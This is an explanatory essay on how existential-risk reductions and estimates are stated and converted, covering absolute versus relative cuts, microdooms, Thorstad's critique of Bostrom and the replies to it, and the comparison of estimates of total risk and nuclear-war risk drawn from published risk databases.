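The next large batch of outcomes is due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The extinction forecasts will remain almost untested, because even the AI experts placed less than a hundredth of the risk they gave for the century before 2030. Survival to 2100 would not settle the argument either, because someone who began by trusting the totals of 1% and 6% equally should then have only 51% credence in the lower one.

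## Stating a reduction in risk

Cutting the risk by 1% from Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 could mean lowering it from 16.67% to either 16.5% or 15.67%. The first is a relative reduction, which removes a fraction of the starting risk, in this case 0.17 percentage points. The second is an absolute reduction, which subtracts a fixed number of percentage points, in this case one, or 6% of the starting risk. Dividing an absolute reduction by the starting risk gives the relative reduction.

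People mix up absolute and relative reductions even when explaining the difference. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023) gave a fall from 20% to 18% as an example of an absolute reduction of 10%. A reader pointed out that the risk should have fallen to 10%, and Thorstad agreed.

Comparing relative reductions in different hazards requires knowing how large the hazards are. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of one hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year and others of 1 in 10 billion or less. Cutting the large one by a tenth does more for human survival than halving all the others.

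### Basis points and microdooms

A basis point, a term borrowed from finance, is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. A microdoom is 1 in a million, so there are 100 microdooms in a basis point. Both units measure absolute reductions, and writers on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong use them to compare grants and careers. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* asked forum users to put a price on a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimated that one more person working in that field would avert 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point. The post calls its own models "extremely naive and simple".

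The table shows how much of a hazard each unit would remove, using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Share removed by one basis point | Share removed by one microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | all of it | 1% |
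| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | more than there is | all of it |

On these figures, 49 microdooms is about 5% of the risk from nuclear war and 49 times the entire risk from asteroids and comets.

Neither unit specifies an outcome or a period. The post on careers defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million probability "of existential risk", which presumably means existential catastrophe, but a reader who sees only the word "doom" may think of extinction. Forum users who tried to price a basis point disagreed about how to word the question, and one of them settled on catastrophes in the next 100 years.

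*Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* uses basis points for cumulative risk over the whole future, and says that cutting this risk by one basis point is a much greater accomplishment than cutting per-century risk by one. How much greater depends on the chance of surviving later centuries. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the chance of surviving all later ones. Ord's figures imply a 5/6 chance for this century and a 60% chance for the rest. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point therefore adds 0.6 basis points to the chance of permanent survival, so cutting cumulative risk by one basis point requires a cut of only about 1.7 basis points this century. If the chance of surviving all later centuries were 1 in 10,000, the same cumulative reduction would require a cut of 100 percentage points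 this century, which is impossible unless catastrophe is otherwise certain.

### One millionth of one percentage point

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that a reduction can look tiny as a change in cumulative risk but be enormous as a change in period risk. Thorstad is criticizing a passage from a 2013 paper by Bostrom.

Bostrom supposes that the Earth will support a billion people for another billion years. That is 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. As quoted by Thorstad, Bostrom says reducing existential risk "by a mere one-millionth of one percentage point" has an expected value of at least a hundred million lives. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^−8, or a hundredth of a microdoom, and 10^16 lives × 10^−8 is 10^8 lives.

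The words "percentage point" make this an absolute reduction, but the passage gives no time period. Thorstad takes it to be a reduction in cumulative risk over the billion years, because a reduction of 10^−8 gives a 10^−8 chance of saving all 10^16 lives only on that reading.

He then asks what per-century risk would give humanity even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long. If the risk r is the same in each of the ten million centuries:

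(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8

This gives r = 1.84 × 10^−6, or about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, which would make the chance of survival about 1 in 9 million, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century. To reach 1.8 in a million, the risk would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay that low for ten million centuries. Thorstad concludes that calling this a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is misleading, though not strictly false.

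He also doubts that anyone alive today can do much about the risk a million centuries from now. Keeping cumulative risk low requires every generation to cooperate, and a single century at 10% adds as much risk as 100,000 centuries at one in a million. Ord, who praised this part of the paper, has suggested a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a diminishing share of a finite budget of existential risk.

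However, 1.8 in a million is the level of risk at which the chance of survival reaches 10^−8, not the change needed to add 10^−8 to the current chance. Dan Keys, a commenter on the blog version, noticed this. He already thought humanity had a better than 10^−8 chance of surviving for a billion years, and asked whether that meant the job was done. Thorstad answered that Bostrom was considering a reduction of 10^−8 from the present level, and that this would be hard even from a lower starting point. He agreed that working out the change from any starting level would be "a more general and interesting way to do the math". The table shows this change for different starting levels, still assuming the same risk in every century.

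| Risk per century at the start | Chance of surviving a billion years | Cut in every century's risk that adds 10^−8 to that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | effectively zero | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10^43 | 82% |
| 2 in a million | about 1 in 490 million | 9% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 22,000 | 0.002% |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | 0.000003% |

Thorstad is right that Bostrom's reduction is not tiny for anyone who expects a risk of 20% in every century, but it is tiny for someone who expects a risk of 1 in 10 million per century.

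### A cut in this century's risk

Thorstad prefers to ask what people would gain by lowering the risk in their own century without changing the risk in later centuries. He uses Ord and Adamczewski's simple model, in which every century has the same risk r of catastrophe and the same value v, and nothing has value after a catastrophe. Letting v stand for one century of survival gives answers in expected centuries, without requiring a view about what makes a century valuable.

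1. Humanity's chance of getting through this century is 1 − r.
2. If it does, it will have completed one century and can expect (1 − r)/r more, which makes 1/r centuries in all. The expected value of the whole future, seen from today, is therefore (1 − r) × v/r.
3. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk lowers it from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr.
4. The gain is fr × v/r, which is fv.

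The risk r cancels out because a higher risk gives people more to remove but shortens the future they are protecting in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk gains half a century, whether that risk is 20% or 2%, and eliminating it gains only one century.

An absolute reduction of f is worth fv/r, so it gains more when the risk is low:

| Risk in every century | Gain from removing 10% of this century's risk | Gain from removing 0.1 percentage points of it |
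|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 years | 6 months |
| 2% | 10 years | 5 years |
| 0.2% | 10 years | 50 years |

Thorstad concludes that, in this model, a high estimate of existential risk either makes no difference to the value of a reduction or lowers it. This is uncomfortable for people who argue that the risk is high in order to persuade others to reduce it. Ord agrees, and says he made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*.

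Reducing the risk in more centuries helps, but less than one might expect. Removing all the risk for N centuries adds the value of N centuries. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every future century adds f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of this century and r is the risk per century. If r is 20%, a 10% cut in every century adds the value of about 56 years, and a 90% cut adds the value of 45 centuries. These results change if later centuries are worth more than this one, for example because more people are alive. If the Nth century is worth N times the first, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r instead of fv, so even a relative cut is worth less when the risk is high.

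### Cutting one hazard among several

In the simple model, r is both the risk that people reduce and the risk that they face afterwards. Most real programmes target one hazard. If that hazard has a risk of b per century and the total is r, removing a fraction f of b this century gains:

f × (b/r) × v

The rest of r is the background risk. It doesn't cancel out, because the programme can't reduce it but it still shortens the future.

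Thorstad applies this to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by 1%, in relative terms. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years. One of their methods put the biological risk at between 0.5% and 2% per century. At 0.5%, a 1% cut is half a basis point. Half a basis point of a million years is 50 years, which for ten billion people comes to 500 billion years of life, at a cost of $0.50 each. (Thorstad's table has $5.00 at this end of the range, but the formula gives $0.50.)

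The table replaces the fixed million years with a constant total risk.

| Total risk assumed | Centuries in which biological risk falls by 1% | Expected survival gained | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, for a million years | this one | 50 years | $0.50 |
| 1% per century | this one | 6 months | $50 |
| 1% per century | all | 50 years | $0.50 |
| 20% per century | this one | 9 days | $1,000 |
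| 20% per century | all | 46 days | $200 |

Thorstad takes Millett and Snyder-Beattie to mean that risk is reduced in every century. But they multiplied by the number of catastrophes expected in one century, so their calculation gives the effect of a reduction in this century only. They may have meant either. At a total risk of 1%, the choice between the two readings changes the cost by a factor of 100.

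At a biological risk of 0.5% per century, humanity would last about 200 centuries on average, not the 10,000 assumed in the original calculation, even if nothing else threatened it. Thorstad makes this point in a footnote, adding that riskier futures contain fewer years of life, so the two have to be estimated together. Ord said he would have liked to see the footnote developed.

### The replies

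Joe Benton, commenting on Thorstad's blog post, gave at least 5% credence to the time-of-perils hypothesis. In his example, the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries, then one in a million per century. With Bostrom's figure of a billion people, the expected number of future lives is about 3.5 × 10^14.

Benton calculated that a relative cut of 1 in 100 million in this century's risk would save about 1.4 million lives in expectation. His own assumptions give about 390,000:

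- The cut removes 10^−8 of a 10% risk, which is 10^−9.
- Humanity then has a 39% chance of surviving the other nine dangerous centuries.
- If it does, it can expect about a million safe centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10^15 lives.

He seems to have treated the relative cut as an absolute one and then counted the danger of the later centuries twice. These errors partly offset each other. His conclusion still holds after correcting them, because the simple model gives only 10 lives for the same relative cut.

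Thorstad would not dispute the method, since his 2022 paper has a formula for the same situation. If the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk adds an expected 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, about 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

Keys offered a simpler explanation. If humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years, and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a billion, its overall chance is one in a million. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% raises the overall chance by 10^−8, the change Bostrom described, without altering the risk in any later century. The long-run chance is a product, so multiplying one factor by 1.01 multiplies the whole by 1.01, however small the other factors are. The wording still matters, because a 1% relative increase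 in the chance of survival lowers the risk only from 99% to 98.99%.

In the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord argued that the programme Bostrom evaluates does not have to bring about the low later risk itself, as long as there is some chance that the risk will fall for other reasons. He noted that the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so natural risks of around 1 in a billion a year do occur. If humanity had even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long, this chance alone would add 1.25 million years to its expected future, more than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. The lowest rates contribute most to the expected length of humanity's future, as they do whenever survival time is averaged over uncertain rates. Ord acknowledged that such an average can be far from typical, since most of it comes from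 an unlikely tail.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping a particular catastrophe. Together these lower the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 100. He considers this a small correction to numbers as large as Bostrom's.

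### Where the disagreement lies

Suppose somebody takes 10^−8 off this century's risk, in absolute terms, and the Earth supports a billion lives per century as in Bostrom's scenario. The expected number of lives gained depends on the hazard afterwards:

| Hazard after this century | Lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 50 |
| A one-in-a-million chance of a billion safe years, otherwise 20% in every century | 150 |
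| A 5% chance of Benton's dangerous period and safe future, otherwise 20% in every century | about 190,000 |
| Benton's dangerous period and safe future, for certain | 3.9 million |
| A 60% chance of a billion safe years, otherwise 20% in every century | 60 million |
| A billion safe years, for certain | 100 million |

Thorstad and his critics could all accept this table. They disagree about which row is closest to the truth.

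The table also shows that one of Ord's remarks is too strong. He suggested that Bostrom's calculation needs only a small chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that risk falls to a very low level. In Bostrom's scenario, that chance gives 150 lives, not 100 million. It would be enough only if the safe futures contained vastly more people than the Earth can hold. But Ord also said that his best guess was much higher, and the 60% implied by his figures in *The Precipice* gives more than half of Bostrom's total.

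A few of the disputed points are about arithmetic and have definite answers. A constant high risk does make Bostrom's figure unreachable, and a one-time reduction changes the chance of long-run survival in proportion. Ord also seems right to complain that Thorstad's title attributes mathematical mistakes to others, when the paper mostly replaces their assumptions about future risk with different ones.

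The main question is how much credence to give a very low later rate, and arithmetic can't settle it. Ord called it "a more contentious assumption" that risk will stay high. Another participant asked him why, since this was the central disagreement, but got no answer in the thread. Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies on those who expect the risk to fall. Replying to Keys, he wrote that "assignments of probability are not arguments, but rather statements in need of argument". That applies to Benton's 5% and both of the 10% figures from Bentham's Bulldog, and equally to a 20% risk in every century for ever. A commenter on the blogger's post similarly complained that the defence works only if some technology can reduce all the other risks to nearly zero, an assumption the original case for reducing risk did not need.

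### A form of words

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* states a reduction in risk almost unambiguously. It considers halving all non-natural risk between 2026 and 2125 while natural risk stays the same. This specifies the causes, the dates and the relative reduction, but a reader still needs the starting risk to calculate the change in percentage points.

A full statement could read:

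> This programme would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause between the start of 2027 and the end of 2126 from 16.7% to 16.6%, compared with what would happen without it. We assume that it has no effect on the hazard rate after 2126.

Giving the risk before and after makes the words "relative" and "absolute" unnecessary. Readers can see that the reduction is 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points, or 1,000 microdooms) and work out that it removes 0.6% of the risk. To find the effect on long-run survival, they can multiply the 0.1 points by their own estimate of the chance of surviving everything after 2126. The figures should be for total risk even when a programme targets one hazard, since another hazard may strike in some of the futures the programme saves.

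Very small reductions need a slightly different form. "From 16.6667% to 16.6618%" accurately expresses a reduction of 49 microdooms, but it makes Ord's 1 in 6 look far more precise than he claimed. A better form is "49 in a million, from a total risk of roughly 1 in 6", stated with the same outcome, dates and assumption about later risk.

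## Putting published figures on a common basis

Most published figures leave out some of what a reader needs to compare them, and people who quote them often change the rest. This procedure limits the damage:

1. Find the original wording. A summary or a later paper may have altered the outcome or the dates.
2. Record the outcome, the start and end dates, any condition, and whether the number is a best estimate, a bound or a modelling assumption. Keep qualifiers such as "at least".
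3. Convert only the period, and only if a constant hazard rate is a reasonable assumption. Start from the least rounded number that the source gives.
4. Leave differences in outcome or condition visible, even if that makes a ranking impossible.

Arithmetic is enough to convert a risk estimate from one period to another, but converting between outcomes also requires judgement. For example, to turn the chance that civilisation collapses into a chance of extinction, someone has to judge how likely a collapse would be to kill everyone.

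### Five estimates of total risk

The philosopher John Leslie gave an estimate in *The End of the World* (1996), the astronomer Martin Rees in *Our Final Century* (2003) and Willard Wells in *Apocalypse When?* (2009). Participants at a conference in Oxford answered the 2008 survey. Simpson calculated his figure in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) from the number of people born so far. The first four rows of the table follow the wording in Aird (2020), a database of estimates. Aird notes that he has not properly read the books by Leslie, Rees and Wells, so anyone relying on those rows should check them against the books.

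| | Figure | Outcome | Dates | Kind of number | Per century, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | At least 30% | Human extinction | Five centuries from 1996 | One author's judgement | At least 6.9% |
| Rees | At least 50% | End of "our present civilization on earth" | 2003 to 2100 | One author's judgement | At least 51%, for the end of civilisation |
| Oxford survey | 19% | Human extinction | 2008 to 2100 | Median of an informal survey | 20% |
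| Wells | 0.3–0.4% a year | Human extinction | The rate as of 2009 | Statistical argument | 26–33% |
| Simpson | 13% | Human extinction | 2016 to 2100 | Statistical argument | 15% |

The conversion hardly changes the survey's figure, which already covers 92 years. Wells's figure changes a great deal because he gave an annual rate, which the table extends to a century.

The estimates in the five rows are not independent. Beard and colleagues say that Leslie and Wells used the doomsday argument, a statistical argument about humanity's place in its own history, to set their starting beliefs. Simpson's figure comes from a version of the same argument. Aird also warns that many people in his database had probably seen each other's estimates.

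### Leslie's five centuries

Leslie wrote that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent", so the 30% is the lowest risk he suggested. The fifth root of 0.7 is 0.931, which gives the 6.9% per century in the table.

Leslie might well reject that conversion. If he thought that most of the danger would come while people were first learning to handle powerful technologies, the early centuries would carry more of the risk. His sentence is compatible with a wide range of risks for the first century. If half the area under his hazard curve fell in that century, the risk for it would be 16%, about the same as Ord's 1 in 6. If all of the area fell there, the risk would be 30%, and if the worst dangers lay further off, it could be close to zero.

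Uncertainty about the size of a constant rate matters less. If Leslie's credence about the rate followed the gamma distribution with a shape of 1, his estimate for the first century would be 7.9% instead of 6.9%. The safest way to quote him is "at least 30% over five centuries". Anyone who needs a figure for one century can add "which would be about 7% a century if the risk were spread evenly".

### Rees and the end of civilisation

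Rees put the odds that our present civilisation survives to the end of the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". Simpson cites this as a 50% probability of human extinction by 2100. Beard and colleagues also list Rees among those who considered the overall probability of human extinction.

Collapse and extinction could differ enormously in probability. If one collapse in ten killed everybody (an invented proportion), a 50% chance of collapse would mean a 5% chance of extinction. Simpson describes his own 13% as "only slightly more optimistic" than the figures from Rees and the Oxford survey. But if Rees's 50% refers to collapse, Simpson would be more pessimistic than Rees under this assumption.

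Simpson also calculates that humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 more years, and calls this consistent with someone else's estimate of about 400 years, based on the lifespans of historical civilisations. Those civilisations ended without humans going extinct, so their lifespans cannot be used to check his result.

Rees's estimate also distorts an average in Aird's database. One version of the database has columns headed "Annualized %" and "Century %", which somebody other than Aird may have added. They convert eight estimates of total risk to a common period and give a mean of 18.2% per century. Rees's 51% is the only one of the eight that concerns the end of present civilisation, and without it the mean is 13.5%. Even that mean combines estimates of extinction with estimates of existential catastrophe.

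The same columns correctly show an error message beside Bostrom's 2002 estimate of at least a 25% chance that an existential disaster "will do us in". Bostrom gave no end date, so the estimate can't be converted.

### How 13% became 20%

The doomsday argument is based on the assumption that each of us is a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If trillions more were to come, we would be among the first few per cent of humanity, which would be unlikely for a random draw. Its conclusion is that the total is probably not that large.

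In Simpson's version, if r people have been born so far, the chance that humanity ends before another B are born is:

B / (B + r)

He assumes 140 million births a year, or 11.8 billion from 2016 to 2100. Adding these to 100 billion past births gives 111.8 billion, and 11.8 ÷ 111.8 is 10.5%. He then allows the number of past births to differ from 100 billion by up to a factor of three in either direction, which raises the result to about 12%, though he reports 13%.

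Other people have quoted this one estimate as 18% and as 20%:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Simpson's estimate for 2016 to 2100 | 13% |
| The same risk as a constant annual rate | 0.166% a year |
| Rounded, as in his abstract | 0.2% a year |
| The rounded rate over the same 84 years | 15.5% |
| The rounded rate over 100 years, as in the version of Aird's database with the added columns | 18.1% |
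| The rounded rate multiplied by 100, which matches the figure in Beard and colleagues | 20% |

Rounding and the longer period each account for about half of the increase from 13% to 18.1%. Rounding first adds 2.5 percentage points, and lengthening the period then adds 2.7. In the reverse order, lengthening the period adds 2.3 points and rounding adds 2.9. Multiplying instead of compounding adds the last 1.9 points.

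The best figure for a full century is about 15%, obtained by extending the unrounded rate by sixteen years. Extending it much further would overstate the risk, because Simpson's hazard rate falls the longer humanity survives. At a constant 0.2% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 350 years, half the 700 years that Simpson gives.

Simpson's wording has also caused confusion. Aird suspected that the 0.2% was not about extinction, because the abstract refers to "global catastrophic risk". But in the body of the paper Simpson calls the same number "an extinction risk", and his formula is about the end of all future births.

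### A risk per birth

Simpson's argument produces a risk per birth, and he needs a forecast of the birth rate to turn that into a risk per year. If births fell to 70 million a year, the annual risk would halve, although nothing would have become safer. Simpson points out that if people came to live almost indefinitely and had few children, his argument would put no significant limit on how long humanity lasts.

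Richard Gott's 1993 version counts years instead of births. Beard and colleagues summarise it as a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity fails to survive another 5,100 years. At a constant rate, that is about 0.05% per century, roughly 300 times lower than Simpson's figure. Nearly all of the gap comes from the choice between births and years. Past births averaged 500,000 a year (100 billion over 200,000 years), while the current rate of 140 million a year is 280 times higher. Measured in births, as in Simpson's version, humanity is therefore using up its expected future 280 times faster than its past average.

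Critics of the doomsday argument reply that a person is more likely to exist if there are more people, and that this cancels the evidence for a short future. Simpson answers that a universe could contain more people because it has more civilisations, without any of them being larger. Beard and colleagues rate this type of argument "very low" for rigour, handling of uncertainty and practical use. They still think it can help someone choose a starting belief before looking at other evidence, which is a much weaker role than providing a forecast for the century.

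### Estimates of nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an engineer, estimated the chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 leads to a world war. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, set out the four numbers in his 2008 calculation:

- Three events in fifty years could have started such a crisis, which is 0.06 a year.
- One of the three did, which gives a probability of 1/3.
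- The chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is 10% to 50%.
- The chance that this use leads to full-scale war is also 10% to 50%.

Multiplying them gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. At a constant rate, that is between 2% and 39% per century.

Rowe and Beard criticise Hellman for leaving out possible starting events, such as the Berlin crisis of 1961, because he did not want to seem alarmist. Adding these events would not change the estimated crisis rate if none of them became a full crisis. With five starting events, their rate would be 5/50 per year and the chance that one becomes a crisis would be 1/5, which still gives one crisis in fifty years. The crisis rate would rise only if Hellman counted Berlin as a second crisis of the same severity.

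The last two numbers matter far more, and they are opinions. People involved in the Cuban missile crisis had estimated the chance of a nuclear weapon being used at between 1% and 50%. Hellman raised the bottom of the range to 10% because they made those estimates before the West learned that Soviet forces had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. Keeping 1% would make the lowest annual figure ten times smaller.

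In 2011 Hellman put the risk of nuclear war over the next century at 10%. According to Rowe and Beard, he took this from the lower end of his earlier range, which was about 0.02% to 0.5% a year, but 0.02% a year converts to only 2% per century. A risk of 10% per century is about 0.1% a year, which is five times the lower end of the range and a fifth of the upper end.

Hellman's 10% chance of nuclear war is a hundred times Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. In a passage quoted in Aird's database, Ord arrives at it by putting the chance of an all-out nuclear war within a hundred years at 5%, and the chance that humanity's potential would not survive such a war at 2%. The two men's estimates of the chance of war differ by only a factor of two. The remaining factor of fifty comes from Ord's 2% estimate.

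Other nuclear estimates in the two sources are just as varied:

| Estimate | Figure | Outcome | Per century, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | 0.001–7% a year | Accidental war between the US and Russia | 0.1–99.9% |
| Lundgren, 2013 | 61% over the first 66 years of the nuclear age | Nuclear war | None, because it concerns the past |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 5% in 100 years | A nuclear war that could set off a collapse | 5% |
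| Oxford survey, 2008 | 1% by 2100 | Extinction from nuclear wars | 1.1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0.005% in 100 years | Extinction, or collapse without recovery | 0.005% |
| Oman, 2012 | 0.001–0.01% | Extinction, probably given one severe nuclear winter | None without the chance of that winter |

Pamlin and Armstrong appear twice, with figures for the same hazard and period that differ by a factor of a thousand. A spreadsheet entry labelled only "Pamlin and Armstrong, nuclear war, 100 years" could contain either figure.

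Lundgren's 61% for 1945 to 2011 works out at an average of 1.4% a year. Using that rate for the future means assuming that the coming decades will be as dangerous as that period, which included the whole Cold War.

Barrett and colleagues' range is so wide that, converted to risk per century, it covers almost every possible answer. Rowe and Beard observe that journalists and policymakers tend to replace such a range with its midpoint or one of its ends, or ignore the risk because so little seems known about it. They argue that an upper end as high as 7% a year is itself a reason to pay attention. The range's midpoint, about 3.5% a year, converts to 97% per century, which nobody in the study gave as a forecast.

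### The two databases

Beard, Rowe and Fox compiled the first of these collections between 2017 and 2020, as a supplement to their review of methods. It covers 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. An early version, in Rowe and Beard's paper, lists the source, probability and methodology of every claim, so readers can easily see whether a number came from a historical record, a model or somebody's opinion. In the final review, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence.

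The headings do not put the probabilities into a common unit. Two of the entries concern accidents with dangerous flu viruses. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year, and 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. Converting either figure to an annual chance for the world would also require the number of laboratories or workers. The per-worker figure is higher, even though a laboratory with several workers should be riskier than one worker. The two figures came from different sets of accident records. Ron Fouchier, who thought that modern precautions prevent nearly all such accidents, used the same model and reached a result more than ten million times lower.

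Aird built on this collection in 2020, while working with the research group Convergence Analysis. He added estimates from less formal sources, such as interviews and articles, and invited readers to suggest more. His columns record who made each estimate, when, what it estimated, and whether he had read the source. He converts every figure to a percentage, with the original form in brackets, but leaves the period and the outcome as the source gave them. He warns that most estimates in the same category are not of exactly the same thing.

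He also divides the estimates between three sheets. The main sheet is mostly for unconditional estimates of existential catastrophe, extinction or something similar, another holds conditional estimates, and a third holds less extreme outcomes. Ord's estimates for nuclear war appear on all three: the 0.1% on the main sheet, the 2% among the conditional estimates and the 5% chance of war among the less extreme outcomes. This prevents readers from mistaking the 2% and the 0.1% for rival estimates of the same risk, but it also separates the 0.1% from the two numbers used to calculate it.

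The conditional sheet includes two estimates by the AI researcher Rohin Shah for one kind of AI catastrophe. He gave about 10% if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing more about it, and about 70%, with much more uncertainty, if AI progress made a sudden leap. His figure on the main sheet is about 5%. Aird adds that he is interpreting comments Shah may not have meant very literally.

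The two databases sometimes record the same source differently. Beard and colleagues state in their appendix that the Oxford survey gave no time frame for its estimates of individual hazards. Aird believes the survey specified the year 2100, but is not certain. Rowe and Beard's early version lists the Stern Review's rate as a 10% probability of extinction by the end of the century, while Aird leaves it out because Stern did not mean it as an estimate.

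CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Beard and Rowe worked on the first database, advises users not to combine estimates without reviewing how they might interact, and to be careful about quoting them in public because they are easy to sensationalise. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum (2020) replied to Beard and colleagues that an analysis of a catastrophe's probability also has to account for its severity. The nuclear estimates support his point, since they depend far more on how bad a war has to be to count than on the length of the period.

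### Standard words and whole curves

Another way to make estimates comparable is to agree on a scale in advance. Rowe and Beard recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns fixed probability ranges to ordinary words. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, "unlikely" 0% to 33%, "very unlikely" 0% to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0% to 1%. A separate term, such as "medium confidence", describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree.

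The confidence term would be useful for existential risk because it could show that astronomers have measured the risk from asteroids, while people have mostly guessed the risk from AI. The probability words would be much less useful. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and for asteroids and comets would both be "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is a thousand times the second. The words also don't specify a period, so a writer would still have to add one.

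Forecasters can avoid most conversions by publishing a whole curve instead of a single number. In 2020, several members of an online forum did this for existential catastrophe, assigning probabilities to intervals up to 2120 and the remainder to "later or never". A reader can take the risk for any period directly from such a curve, without assuming a constant rate. The average of the first eight curves gave a 19.3% probability of catastrophe before 2120, close to Ord's total, with 2040 as the most likely year for it. Under a constant rate, the most likely year would have been the first.

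A curve lets readers compare estimates for the same date, but the estimates may still cover different outcomes. Participants were asked about existential catastrophe, but one estimated only the risk of human extinction, which he worked out from forecasts of catastrophes that kill more than 95% of people. Another dated the catastrophe to the moment when it became too late to prevent. Each curve therefore needs a written definition of the event it covers.
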